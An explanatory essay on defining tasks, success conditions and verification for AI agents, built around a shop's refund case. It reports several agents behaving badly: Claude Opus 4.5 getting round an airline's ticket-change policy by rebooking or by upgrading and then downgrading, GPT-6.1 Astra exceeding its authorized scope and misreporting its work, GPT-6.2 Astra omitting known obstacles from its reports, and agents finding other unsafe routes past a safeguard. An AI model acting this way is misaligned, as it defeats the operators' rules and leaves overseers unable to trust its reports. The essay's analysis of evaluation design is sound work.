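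Models that asked more often didn't always improve more. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt and gained 32 percentage points, the same as Sonnet 4.5, which asked in 73%. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and didn't improve, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and its score rose from 69% to 91%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models and compared the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. They wrote each of 48 tasks in a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the full request, 25% when the goal was vague and 12.5% when the goal was missing.

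When constraints were missing, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full information. But every one of those runs broke a rule that the researchers had removed from the request, so none counted as a success. The agents can't fairly be blamed for breaking rules they were never told, but the result shows that work can look complete when it isn't what the user would have accepted.

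Across the six shortened versions, the agents asked questions in only 26.6% of runs with one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Nobody answered, so some of the failures are runs in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent may notice that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has little reason to ask about a prohibition that nobody mentioned.

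### Whose goal counts

Order 1182 involves more than one person's goal. The customer wants a lamp. The operator, the business that deploys the agent and sets its rules, is the shop, which wants to keep its customers and limit its costs. The man waiting for the cool lamp hasn't instructed the agent, but its actions may leave him worse off. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, and warns against letting some people impose their views on others.

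One workable approach is to settle who decides what. The shop decides which remedies exist and how much they may cost, because it pays for them. The customer chooses among those remedies, because the policy lets her. The waiting man has no say over her order, but the shop's promise to him limits what the agent may give her. On this view, the manager was wrong to write "refund" because that choice belonged to the customer.

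This doesn't settle every conflict. Suppose replacements cost the shop more than refunds, so it tells its agent to say that only refunds are available. The shop may change its policy, but while the policy offers both, the agent would be deceiving the customer about her options. If honesty limits what an operator may ask, as it surely should, the agent should refuse.

Somebody still has to set those limits, and Gabriel argues that the main challenge is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. The people who deploy an agent have to specify beforehand who has the right to decide, because the agent can't discover this from the order records.

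### Ask, state an assumption or decline

Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. In a simple case, let q be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question. If the user is sure to give the right answer, asking is worthwhile when

q · L > c

In the previous section, a wrong remedy loses $30. If 40% of customers who write such a message want their money back, sending a replacement without asking loses $12 on average, so it is worth asking a question that costs $2 in delay and patience. If only 3% want their money back, the expected loss is 90 cents, and the agent can state an assumption instead: "We are sending a new lamp. Reply today if you would rather have a refund." Stating the assumption also reduces L, because the customer can correct the mistake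 before the parcel leaves. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Agents often misjudge q because they don't notice that something is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models either full software bug reports or summaries that left out much of the detail. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. This fell to 18% when the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Training may help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to seek clarification that asked about 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in a different test. It decided correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, including the fully specified ones.

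Agents may also give too little weight to L. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a project. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64% when it could have spread through a shared or live system. Their success depended heavily on how precisely the user identified the target. When the request named it exactly, the agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%.

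The inequality assumes that the user knows the answer, but users often don't know technical details. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Deepseek-v2 asked about implementation details that a user might well not know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which missing details affect success in 700 software tasks and which questions users can answer.

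The timing of a question also affects how much work is wasted. In an example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), an agent spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it realizes that the user meant fiscal quarters. An early question would have saved that work. The agent can also keep working while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that carries on with tasks that don't depend on the answer and withdraws the question if it finds the answer in existing records. The shop's agent could check the stock of both lamps while the customer decides.

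Agents can also ask fewer questions when the user is busy. In one set of 300 attempts, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, and it asked 266 questions. In another set, they told it that the user was a busy executive, and it asked 124. With fewer than half as many questions, it kept about two thirds of the improvement in its average score.

An agent should decline when no answer would make the work permissible. If the customer demands the lamp the shop has promised to someone else, asking whether she is sure doesn't help. The agent can refuse that part and offer the remaining remedies. If the work is permissible but the agent can't reach the user, and a wrong guess would do irreversible damage, it should leave the work unfinished and report why.

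### When tasks and goals come apart

Even if the agent asks and the customer chooses a replacement, every task can succeed and she can still end up without a working lamp. For instance, the new switch might fail after three weeks. The goal can also be met when a task fails. Suppose the agent can't send a replacement because the shop has no lamps left, but the customer discovers that the lamp she received only has a loose bulb and tightens it. She now has a working lamp, but not because of anything the agent did.

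Whoever assigns a task is therefore predicting that its success will achieve the goal or make it more likely. The shop can test this prediction by asking a sample of customers a month later whether they got what they wanted. If 40 out of 100 customers who received correct refunds are still looking for a lamp, the manager is assigning the wrong tasks, even though the agent is carrying them out well.

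## Success condition: the test that says whether the task is done

The manager's success condition for order 1182 is "The payment records show a $25 refund to this customer for the lamp". This is easy to check, but the agent can meet it without asking the customer what she wants, so the shop needs a better condition.

A success condition is a function that takes an outcome or a trajectory and returns true or false. It returns a value for every input, including attempts that its author never imagined. The manager was thinking of an agent that either pays or forgets to pay, but the condition as worded is also true for an agent that pays $25 twice, or one that pays the right sum and then cancels the kettle.

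A success condition gives a false pass if it is true of an attempt that the shop would call a failure if it knew all the facts. It gives a false fail if it is false of an attempt that the shop would accept. The script that reads the records can add its own errors, for instance by reading an old copy, but even a perfect script will give wrong results where the condition is wrong.

### States, actions and trajectories

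The simplest conditions describe only the final state, such as "one $25 refund for the lamp is on record". They suit tasks where the shop doesn't care how the agent gets there.

A postcondition is narrower. It states what should be true after one particular action. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a way of writing such claims in 1969, now usually printed as {P} A {Q}. It means that if P is true before the action A starts, and A finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the refund:

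{no refund for the lamp is on record} pay $25 for the lamp {exactly one $25 refund for the lamp is on record}

The first part of the formula, the precondition, matters as much as the last. If a refund is already on record, the same payment produces a second refund. The formula is still correct, but it doesn't apply because its precondition is false. The formula also doesn't require the payment to finish, so an agent that waits forever for the payment service doesn't violate it. This is another reason why a task needs a deadline.

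Some requirements concern moments that the final state doesn't preserve. The $50 rule is one, since the agent can break it and then correct the balance. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, can express such a rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, use it to define safety properties of an agent's plan. Two of its operators are enough here:

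- F refunded: "Eventually, a refund for the lamp is on record."
- G (pays more than $50 → approved): "Always, if the agent is paying a refund of more than $50, a human has already approved it."

F requires its statement to be true at least once, and G requires its statement to be true at every moment. If the agent breaks the G rule, the attempt fails immediately and can't be repaired. The F statement can't be declared false until the attempt ends, because the agent might still pay.

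"Eventually" also allows the refund to be undone. If the agent refunds the lamp and takes the money back a minute later, F refunded is still true. To require the refund to last, we can combine the operators into "eventually always refunded". In a trajectory that ends, this means the same as "refunded in the last state", so a condition on the final state is a special case of a condition on the trajectory.

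It is easy to make mistakes when translating a rule into a formula. "Refunds above $50 need approval" might become "eventually the agent pays, and eventually a human approves", which would be satisfied even if the approval came the day after the payment. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A syntax checker can't detect this kind of error, because a formula with the wrong meaning can still be well formed.

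### Five versions for order 1182

Suppose the manager now assigns the agent the whole complaint, "Resolve the complaint on order 1182", and tries five success conditions in turn:

1. The agent says that the complaint is resolved.
2. The complaint's ticket is closed.
3. A refund exists on the order.
4. Exactly one $25 refund for the lamp exists.
5. The agent applied the remedy the customer chose, nothing else changed, the agent passed no approval limit, and it told the customer the truth.

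The table applies each version to seven possible attempts. If the shop knew everything, it would call the first five failures. The last two are successes. "Right" means the version gives the correct verdict.

| What happens | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The payment fails. The agent says all is resolved but leaves the ticket open. | false pass | right | right | right | right |
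| B. The payment fails. The agent says all is resolved and closes the ticket. | false pass | false pass | right | right | right |
| C. The agent refunds the $40 kettle by mistake, reports success and closes the ticket. | false pass | false pass | false pass | right | right |
| D. The agent refunds $25 for the lamp without asking, reports success and closes the ticket. The customer wanted a lamp. | false pass | false pass | false pass | false pass | right |
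| E. The agent warns that a replacement can take three weeks and leaves out that most take two days. She chooses the refund, and the agent pays $25, reports success and closes the ticket. | false pass | false pass | false pass | false pass | false pass |
| F. She chooses a new lamp. The agent sends it, says it is on its way, and leaves the ticket open until it arrives. | false fail | false fail | false fail | false fail | right |
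| G. She chooses the refund. The agent pays $25, reports success and closes the ticket. Meanwhile, a clerk corrects her phone number. | right | right | right | right | false fail |

Version 1 tests for a sentence in the trajectory, which the agent can write regardless of what happened. Version 2 checks the ticket's status in the shop's records, but the agent sets that status itself, so the test still relies on the agent's own claim. Version 3 is the first that the agent can't satisfy just by claiming success, because the payment service has to accept the refund.

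Version 4 specifies the exact amount, item and number of payments, but it still accepts attempt D, although the customer wanted a lamp, and rejects attempt F, although she got one. Describing the refund more precisely can't fix this, because the condition specifies the remedy, and the customer had the right to choose it.

Version 5 fixes this by referring to her choice, but each of its clauses raises a new question. If "nothing else changed" covers the whole database, the agent fails if a clerk corrects a record, and even attempt F passes only if we count the drop in the warehouse's stock as part of sending the lamp. "The truth" has to mean more than the absence of false sentences, or attempt E would pass. And if the customer never answers, she has chosen no remedy, so the manager has to decide whether the attempt failed or the task ended when the agent sent the question.

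The manager can repair these clauses. "The agent changed nothing except the refund, the ticket and its messages" fixes the problem with the clerk, and "told her every fact about the remedies that would probably affect her choice" fixes the one with the delivery times. A script can compare payment records, but the second repair requires somebody to judge which facts would probably have affected her choice.

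### How existing tests write their conditions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model plays the customer. The test's success function can use both the final databases and the full conversation history. There are five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them. The right-hand column shows them applied to order 1182.

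| Check | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | Whether the final records match the expected ones | The database contains the lamp's refund and is otherwise as expected |
| Status assertion | Whether a particular fact is true in the final state | The lamp's status is "refunded" |
| Communicated information | Whether the agent told the customer what it had to | The agent's messages mention the $25 |
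| Natural-language assertion | Whether a sentence about the conversation is true | "The agent asked which remedy she wanted" |
| Action matching | Whether each expected tool call occurred | The log contains the refund call |

The telephone tasks use only assertions about the final state. This suits them because the customer has to do part of the work. For example, the agent may have to talk her through switching off airplane mode on her simulated phone. The test then checks whether the phone is connected, regardless of the steps they took.

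Barres and colleagues build these tasks out of small pieces. Each piece has a function that creates a fault, one that fixes it and one that tests the result. For example, the first turns on airplane mode, the second turns it off, and the third checks whether the phone has service. The software confirms that the test fails until the last fix is made and then passes. They combined 15 groups of faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them.

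The manager could test a condition for order 1182 in the same way. It should be false before the agent starts, false after half the work and true after a correct solution. Version 3 would be true before the agent starts if the customer had already received a refund for the kettle last week.

Action matching, unlike the assertions, rejects an agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route. Anthropic's guide to evaluations combines several kinds of check in an invented refund case. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, a model judges whether the agent showed empathy, the conversation may last ten turns at most, and the log must contain a refund call of $100 or less. If the last check only requires that such a call occurs, it is an "eventually" condition, and an agent that refunds $80 and then another $500 would satisfy it. To forbid the second payment, the shop needs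 an "always" condition that limits every refund call to $100.

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, take the strictest approach to the final state. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, in which agents click and type as people do. An agent gets a reward of 1 if the complete state of the apps equals the target state, and 0 otherwise:

r = 1 if s = s_target, and r = 0 if not

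They chose this method because two others have faults. Rewarding an agent for imitating a human's recorded actions rejects other routes that are just as good. Checking only for the change the user asked for misses anything else the agent does. An agent could book the requested flight, also send the user's card details to a stranger, and still pass.

Comparing the complete state catches the extra message if the state includes messages. It works well in a sandbox where nobody else makes changes and each task has one correct result, such as a new calendar entry with a given title. For a task like "write to Anna and apologize", thousands of end states would be acceptable, and a check against a single target would reject almost all of them. The comparison is also harder in the shop, because clerks and other customers change the records all day.

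### When an error message is wrong

A tool's reply may also fail to match what happened, as when a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) call a tool atomic if its reply always reflects what it did. They list four ways real tools fail to be atomic: a reply can time out after the action has begun, a change can take a while to appear in the records, a tool can complete only part of the work, and somebody else can alter the records in the meantime.

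In the proposed remedy, when a tool's reply is ambiguous, the software around the tool reads the records and tests the action's postcondition before trying again. This test can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because a recent change may not be visible yet. Each attempt also carries a key, which lets services that support such keys recognize a repeated request and act on it only once.

They tried this in a simulated environment with a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They tested two methods on each task at three fault levels, with 25 runs of each combination, or 300 in all. At the high fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the action had started. "Plain retry" in the table means the agent repeated a failed call without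 checking the records.

| Task | Faults | Success, plain retry | Success, check first | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
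| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking first reduced duplicates in every row. With only 25 runs on each side, the reduction is statistically significant in four of the six rows. For activation at the low and medium levels, the p-values are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's text in one place calls all the reductions significant.

With high faults and plain retry, 24 of the 25 invoice runs counted as successes and 19 contained a duplicate, so at least 18 successful runs contained a duplicate. The postcondition required only that an invoice with the right number and amount exist, so an agent that wrote it twice still passed. At high faults, every activation run with the check also counted as a success, including the five with duplicates. The instruction for this task required "exactly one" message, but the formal condition in the paper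 covers only the customer's status and activation date, not the number of messages.

In a separate trial on the activation task, Mansoor and colleagues added a third method that checked the records but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying, and 58% for plain retry. They conclude that the check produced most of the benefit. Retrying can repair a real failure, but it also gives the agent another chance to duplicate something.

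### The flight that Claude Opus 4.5 changed

Some airline tasks in τ²-Bench involve a customer who wants to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the model is expected to refuse. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests, the model instead found two ways around the rule. It sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. It also upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, since tickets in that cabin could be changed. In some cases it moved the customer back down afterwards. The benchmark scored these attempts as failures.

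Anthropic has described the behaviour in different ways. The launch announcement called the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" way to solve the problem, as quoted by the blogger dave-engineer (2025) in *claude opus 4.5 system card*. The guide to evaluations said that the model had found a better solution for the user. Anthropic's system card praised the model's helpfulness but said that the behaviour showed a gap between following the letter of the instructions and following their spirit.

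The first argument for passing the attempt is that the airline's own policy allows both steps of the upgrade. The passenger also pays the difference in fare, so the airline receives money for the flexibility it sells. A human clerk who suggested the same thing to somebody rearranging a trip after a death in the family would probably be thanked. It also seems unfair to blame an agent for using a permission in its instructions.

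The case against it rests on the rule's purpose. The airline sells basic economy cheaply because passengers can't change it. If any agent can turn such a ticket into a flexible one and back again, the restriction has no effect. The airline, like the shop, decides which remedies it offers. On this view, the agent gave away something that belonged to the airline, and its sympathy for the customer doesn't settle whether it was allowed to.

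An agent that upgrades the passenger and leaves them in the higher cabin should pass, because the passenger has bought a ticket that permits changes and the airline does not seem to have lost anything. If the agent then moves the passenger back down, it should fail, because the result is a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy rules out. Whether cancelling and rebooking should pass depends on whether the airline's rules allowed the cancellation. If the success condition is that the agent refuses the request, all three fail, and the first is a false fail.

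The original condition was a poor measure on either reading. Anthropic's guide recommends writing tasks so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and so that the description makes clear everything the grader checks. This task met neither standard. In the original airline section, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the section, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, so the gap between them grew from 0.1 to 10.4 points. The corrections also covered other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only some of that change.

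Anthropic found that the model stopped looking for a path to a modification once the policy clearly said that its purpose was to prevent any such path. The original rule had forbidden only a method. Businesses that care about the result should forbid the result itself, as the new wording did, although the airline would then also have to say whether a passenger may upgrade and stay upgraded.

### Constraints and scope

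A constraint specifies what must stay unchanged or must not happen while the agent works. The agent's scope is the systems, data and actions it is authorized to use for the task. The success condition should include both, because a user who forbids something doesn't consider the task done if the agent did it to complete the task. For example, if the agent finds the customer's new address by reading a colleague's private mail, the attempt fails even though the lamp arrives.

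Dantas and colleagues define a measure that reflects this. The safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly and without violating the safety property φ:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and in accordance with φ) / (all tasks)

The safe success rate counts only attempts in which the agent applies the right remedy and keeps to all the rules, so an agent that refuses every request scores zero. Separate scores for remedies and rules can't replace it. Suppose the agent applies the right remedy in 80 of 100 complaints and keeps to all the rules in 90. The safe success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the ten attempts that broke a rule also applied the right remedy.

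Blocking forbidden actions doesn't necessarily help agents complete more tasks safely and correctly. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study, but it shows why a shop shouldn't judge a safeguard by the number of payments it blocks.

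A combined condition alone doesn't show why a task failed. The manager will want to know whether the agent picked the wrong remedy or picked the right one and broke the $50 rule, because the fixes are different. Recording whether each clause is true provides that information, but the task is still done only when all of them are true.

The rate depends on what φ contains, which is the harder problem. When Huang and colleagues left the constraints out of their requests, every run that finished the work broke an unstated rule. If φ had listed only the stated rules, many of those runs would have counted as safe successes.

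### Why nobody can list every side effect

A manager who tries to write φ in full might begin with "don't cancel the kettle", "don't change the customer's address" and "don't refund anybody else". The list has no natural end. If the shop's records held only 300 yes-or-no facts, they could be in 2^300 different states, a number with 91 digits. One short rule can cover many states, but the manager can only write rules about effects that come to mind, and every new tool gives the agent new ways to have an effect. Whether an effect is bad also depends on the situation, since a $10 voucher may be a kind gesture in one complaint and an unauthorized gift in another.

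The usual solution is to list the permitted changes and forbid the rest. A manager might write, "The agent may add one refund, update this ticket and write to this customer. Everything else stays unchanged." This rule replaces an endless list of prohibitions and also covers records the manager doesn't know about.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty, which they named the frame problem. A logical description of an action has to state what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes. Planning languages commonly solve this with the convention that anything an action's description doesn't mention stays the same. The designer of a planner's model makes this true within the model, but in a shop, things the description doesn't mention may still change.

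Comparing the state before and after can also miss much of what the agent does. The agent may read other customers' orders without altering them. It may change something and restore it before the end, as when it refunds $65 and then charges $40 back. It may send information to a system whose records the shop can't see. Catching these actions requires an "always" condition on the trajectory, under which every tool call, including those that only read data, must fall within the agent's scope.

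The comparison also picks up changes that the agent didn't make, such as the clerk's correction in attempt G. A log of the agent's actions helps separate these from the agent's changes, but it misses indirect effects. If the agent writes "cancel" in a message and an automatic system cancels the whole order in response, the log shows only a permitted message. The shop needs the comparison to notice the cancelled kettle and the log to find out who caused it.

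Finally, "everything else unchanged" doesn't specify which changes the work requires. Sending a lamp lowers the stock, creates a shipping label and adds an entry to the accounts. If the manager leaves one of these off the list of permitted changes, every correct attempt fails. Failing a correct attempt is a less serious mistake than passing a wrong one, because whoever did the work will usually complain, whereas nobody may notice a cancelled kettle order until the customer asks for the kettle.

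### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of its authority

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model, partly because in internal tests it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

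Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult work and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model stops before the task is complete. Jain said that balancing keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles remains hard. The two aims conflict whenever the permitted route is blocked. If the shop's payment tool rejects a refund, a lazy agent gives up at once, a good one looks for another permitted method or asks the manager, and an overeager one uses somebody else's login. If the success condition is only that the refund was issued, the lazy agent fails, but the overeager one may pass.

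The problem doesn't seem to grow steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the preceding model, reports a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran the test itself and covered only one kind of situation, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra always stays in scope.

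OpenAI has since released other models. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for operating desktop software, came out in October. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI says the new Terra is more likely than the previous one to stay within scope and to admit what it couldn't do. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models after a pause, and had first cut off their internet access, which limits what a model can reach during training, whatever it tries to do.

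The reporting problem has been harder to fix. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. On order 1182, such an agent might send the new lamp, stay within every limit and fail to mention that the courier couldn't promise delivery by Saturday. The shop's database would be correct, but the customer would find out on Saturday that she had no present to give.

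## Verifiability: whether anyone can establish that the condition holds

The most carefully defined success condition for order 1182 requires the agent to apply the remedy the customer chose. This is closer to what the shop wants than requiring a $25 entry in the payment records, but the shop can use it only if somebody can find out what she chose. A success condition is verifiable if someone other than the agent can establish whether it holds, using an acceptable amount of time and money and evidence that the agent can't alter.

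### Five properties

This definition combines five properties that people often treat as one. The condition has to be well defined, so that two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether it holds. Somebody has to be able to observe the evidence. A third party who wasn't present has to be able to confirm it. The check has to be feasible with the resources available. The agent must not be able to change the evidence without changing the fact it stands for. Each condition in the table has the property in the left column and those in the rows above it, but lacks the property in the middle column.

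| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A clear definition | Observable evidence | "The lamp was intact when it left the warehouse." It was or it wasn't, but nobody opened the box to look. |
| Observable evidence | Confirmation by a third party | "The clerk promised the customer delivery by Saturday." Both of them heard the promise on the phone, but nobody recorded the call. |
| Confirmation by a third party | An affordable check | "The switch failed because of a fault in manufacture." A laboratory could establish this for $400, but the lamp costs $25. |
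| An affordable check | Evidence the agent can't alter | "The customer chose the refund." Anyone at the shop can look up her choice in the order record, but the agent fills in that field. |

The payment service's record of the lamp's refund has all five properties. The agent can add an entry only by sending the money, which is what the entry is supposed to show.

The shop can fill each gap in the table. A photograph taken at packing would show whether the lamp was intact, and a recording of the call would let a manager hear the promise. The laboratory could test one in 200 failed switches, which would cost $2 per complaint and show how common the fault is, but leave most individual complaints unsettled. The customer could choose her remedy on a web page that the agent can read but not fill in. The shop has to arrange most of this before the agent starts, because the photograph and the recording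 can't be made afterwards.

### What the parties know and what a court can establish

In the economics of contracts, a fact is observable if the parties to a contract both know it, and verifiable if they could also prove it to a court. Oliver Hart and John Moore relied on this distinction in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller agree on a trade that may take place later. By then, both know what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. A court can't establish either number, so it couldn't enforce a clause that tied the price to them. It can see only whether the trade took place and what the parties paid.

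The contract is therefore incomplete, and the parties renegotiate when circumstances change. A seller who has already bought a special machine for the deal may then have to give up part of the benefit. A seller who expects this will invest less from the start.

The shop's script, like the court, can't verify what the two parties agreed. If the agent and the customer settle on a refund by phone, both know the terms, but the script can check only that money moved. The shop's position can be worse than the one in the model, because often only the agent observed what happened. When an agent reports that it read the whole returns policy before it paid, the customer can't contradict it.

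Some economists, including Eric Maskin, have shown that a contract can sometimes get around the problem by requiring both parties to report what they know and penalizing them when their reports conflict. Under certain assumptions, both will then tell the truth. The shop can use a simple version by emailing the customer, "You chose a refund. Is that right?" Her answer is better evidence than the agent's entry alone, although her own interests may influence it.

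Hart and Moore's later work on ownership suggests another approach, which is to settle who decides if the contract gives no usable answer. The shop could let any customer reopen a complaint within 30 days without proof. The shop would pay for some dishonest claims, but it would no longer need to establish what each customer said on the phone.

### The claim that checking is easier than doing

For some work, checking a result takes far less effort than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook connects this to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less if people can easily check its output.

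The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post from 2025, goes further. His "law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five features that make a task easy to verify:

- there is an objective answer to what counts as a good solution;
- a check takes only seconds;
- one can check many solutions at once;
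- the check has little noise, so its verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's list is about training, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the score on each. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly wants an environment that can restart for each attempt, allows many attempts and can reward them (quoted in Willison, 2025). A shop that wants to know whether one refund went through doesn't need a ranking and may accept a check that takes ten minutes. But it needs evidence that the agent can't alter, which neither researcher lists as a separate requirement.

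Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Solutions to a competition math problem are hard to mark until somebody writes down the answer, and a program is hard to check until somebody writes tests for it. Other tasks take more work to check than to do. Verifying every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a hypothesis that a scientist proposes in a minute can take years to test.

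Anyone can check a finished Sudoku in a few minutes. It is correct if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and if the digits printed in the puzzle are unchanged. The second condition is easy to forget. If a verifier checks only the rows, columns and boxes, an agent that can overwrite the printed digits can pass by returning any valid grid. The verifier should therefore keep its own copy of the puzzle and compare the finished grid with it.

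Some claims about software are much easier to verify than others. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike notes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program. If a model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. The claim that a program has no bugs is much harder to check because it covers every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

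A mathematical proof can cover all those inputs at once. If the agent writes the proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, however hard the proof was to find. But the proof shows only that the code meets its written specification. If the specification for the shop's refund function requires only that no payment exceed the price of the item, a function that pays the same refund twice can still be proved to meet it.

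A business strategy is harder to check than either. Suppose an agent recommends that the shop expand abroad to earn $1 million a year from foreign sales within five years. The condition is clear, and an accountant can easily check it in five years, but the shop has to decide now whether to accept the agent's work. Even the eventual result will be weak evidence about the advice. If the shop initially thinks the strategy is equally likely to be good or bad, and good strategies reach such a target 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, reaching the target raises the probability that the strategy was good only from 50% to 60%.

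### Why checking isn't easier in general

Sudoku and factoring may make checking look easier than it usually is. Both belong to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The conjecture does not cover work outside NP, where checking the work may be harder than doing it.

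The standard counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Defenders of the claim reply that nobody has to accept a puzzling solution. If the agent returns a program that stops only if some unsolved problem in mathematics has a certain answer, the user can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This works when the difficulty is visible, but less well when a solution looks ordinary and contains a hidden flaw, especially if whoever produced it had a reason to hide it. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, but a reviewer has to assess whatever they are given. Someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app may be unable to tell whether the code has a security hole, and describing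 the desired behaviour precisely enough for a formal check can take as much work as writing the code.

The counterexample shows that the claim isn't true in general, but it matters less when whoever sets the task can restrict which solutions count. If every loop in the program must have a fixed limit on its repetitions, it is easy to check that the program stops. The shop can require its agent to issue refunds through a tool that accepts an order number, an item and an amount, and forbid it from writing its own database commands. The restriction will rule out some good solutions, but somebody can check the ones that remain.

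Checking can also be too hard even when it is easier than doing the task. For example, auditing a small shop's books may take a tenth of the effort of keeping them and still cost more than the shop can pay.

### Code, models and people as verifiers

A script can read the payment records after every complaint for a fraction of a cent, and it always gives the same result for the same records. It can check only what its author thought of and what the records contain. Faulty tests are common enough to distort agents' published scores.

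A language model can also read the messages and judge whether the agent warned the customer about the delivery time. Its verdict may depend on the agent's wording, and the model may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two are similar models.

A person can phone the customer, which neither the script nor a model reading the transcript can do. But if a clerk earns $30 an hour and spends four minutes on each complaint, each check costs $2. People also get tired and miss things, and a clerk who sees only the agent's summary knows only what the agent put in it. Some work needs an expert with a detailed marking scheme, which costs far more.

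The shop can therefore run the script on every complaint, have a model check the messages, and have a clerk phone a random sample of customers. The sample also lets the shop estimate how often the script and the model are wrong.

### How many accepted attempts are real successes

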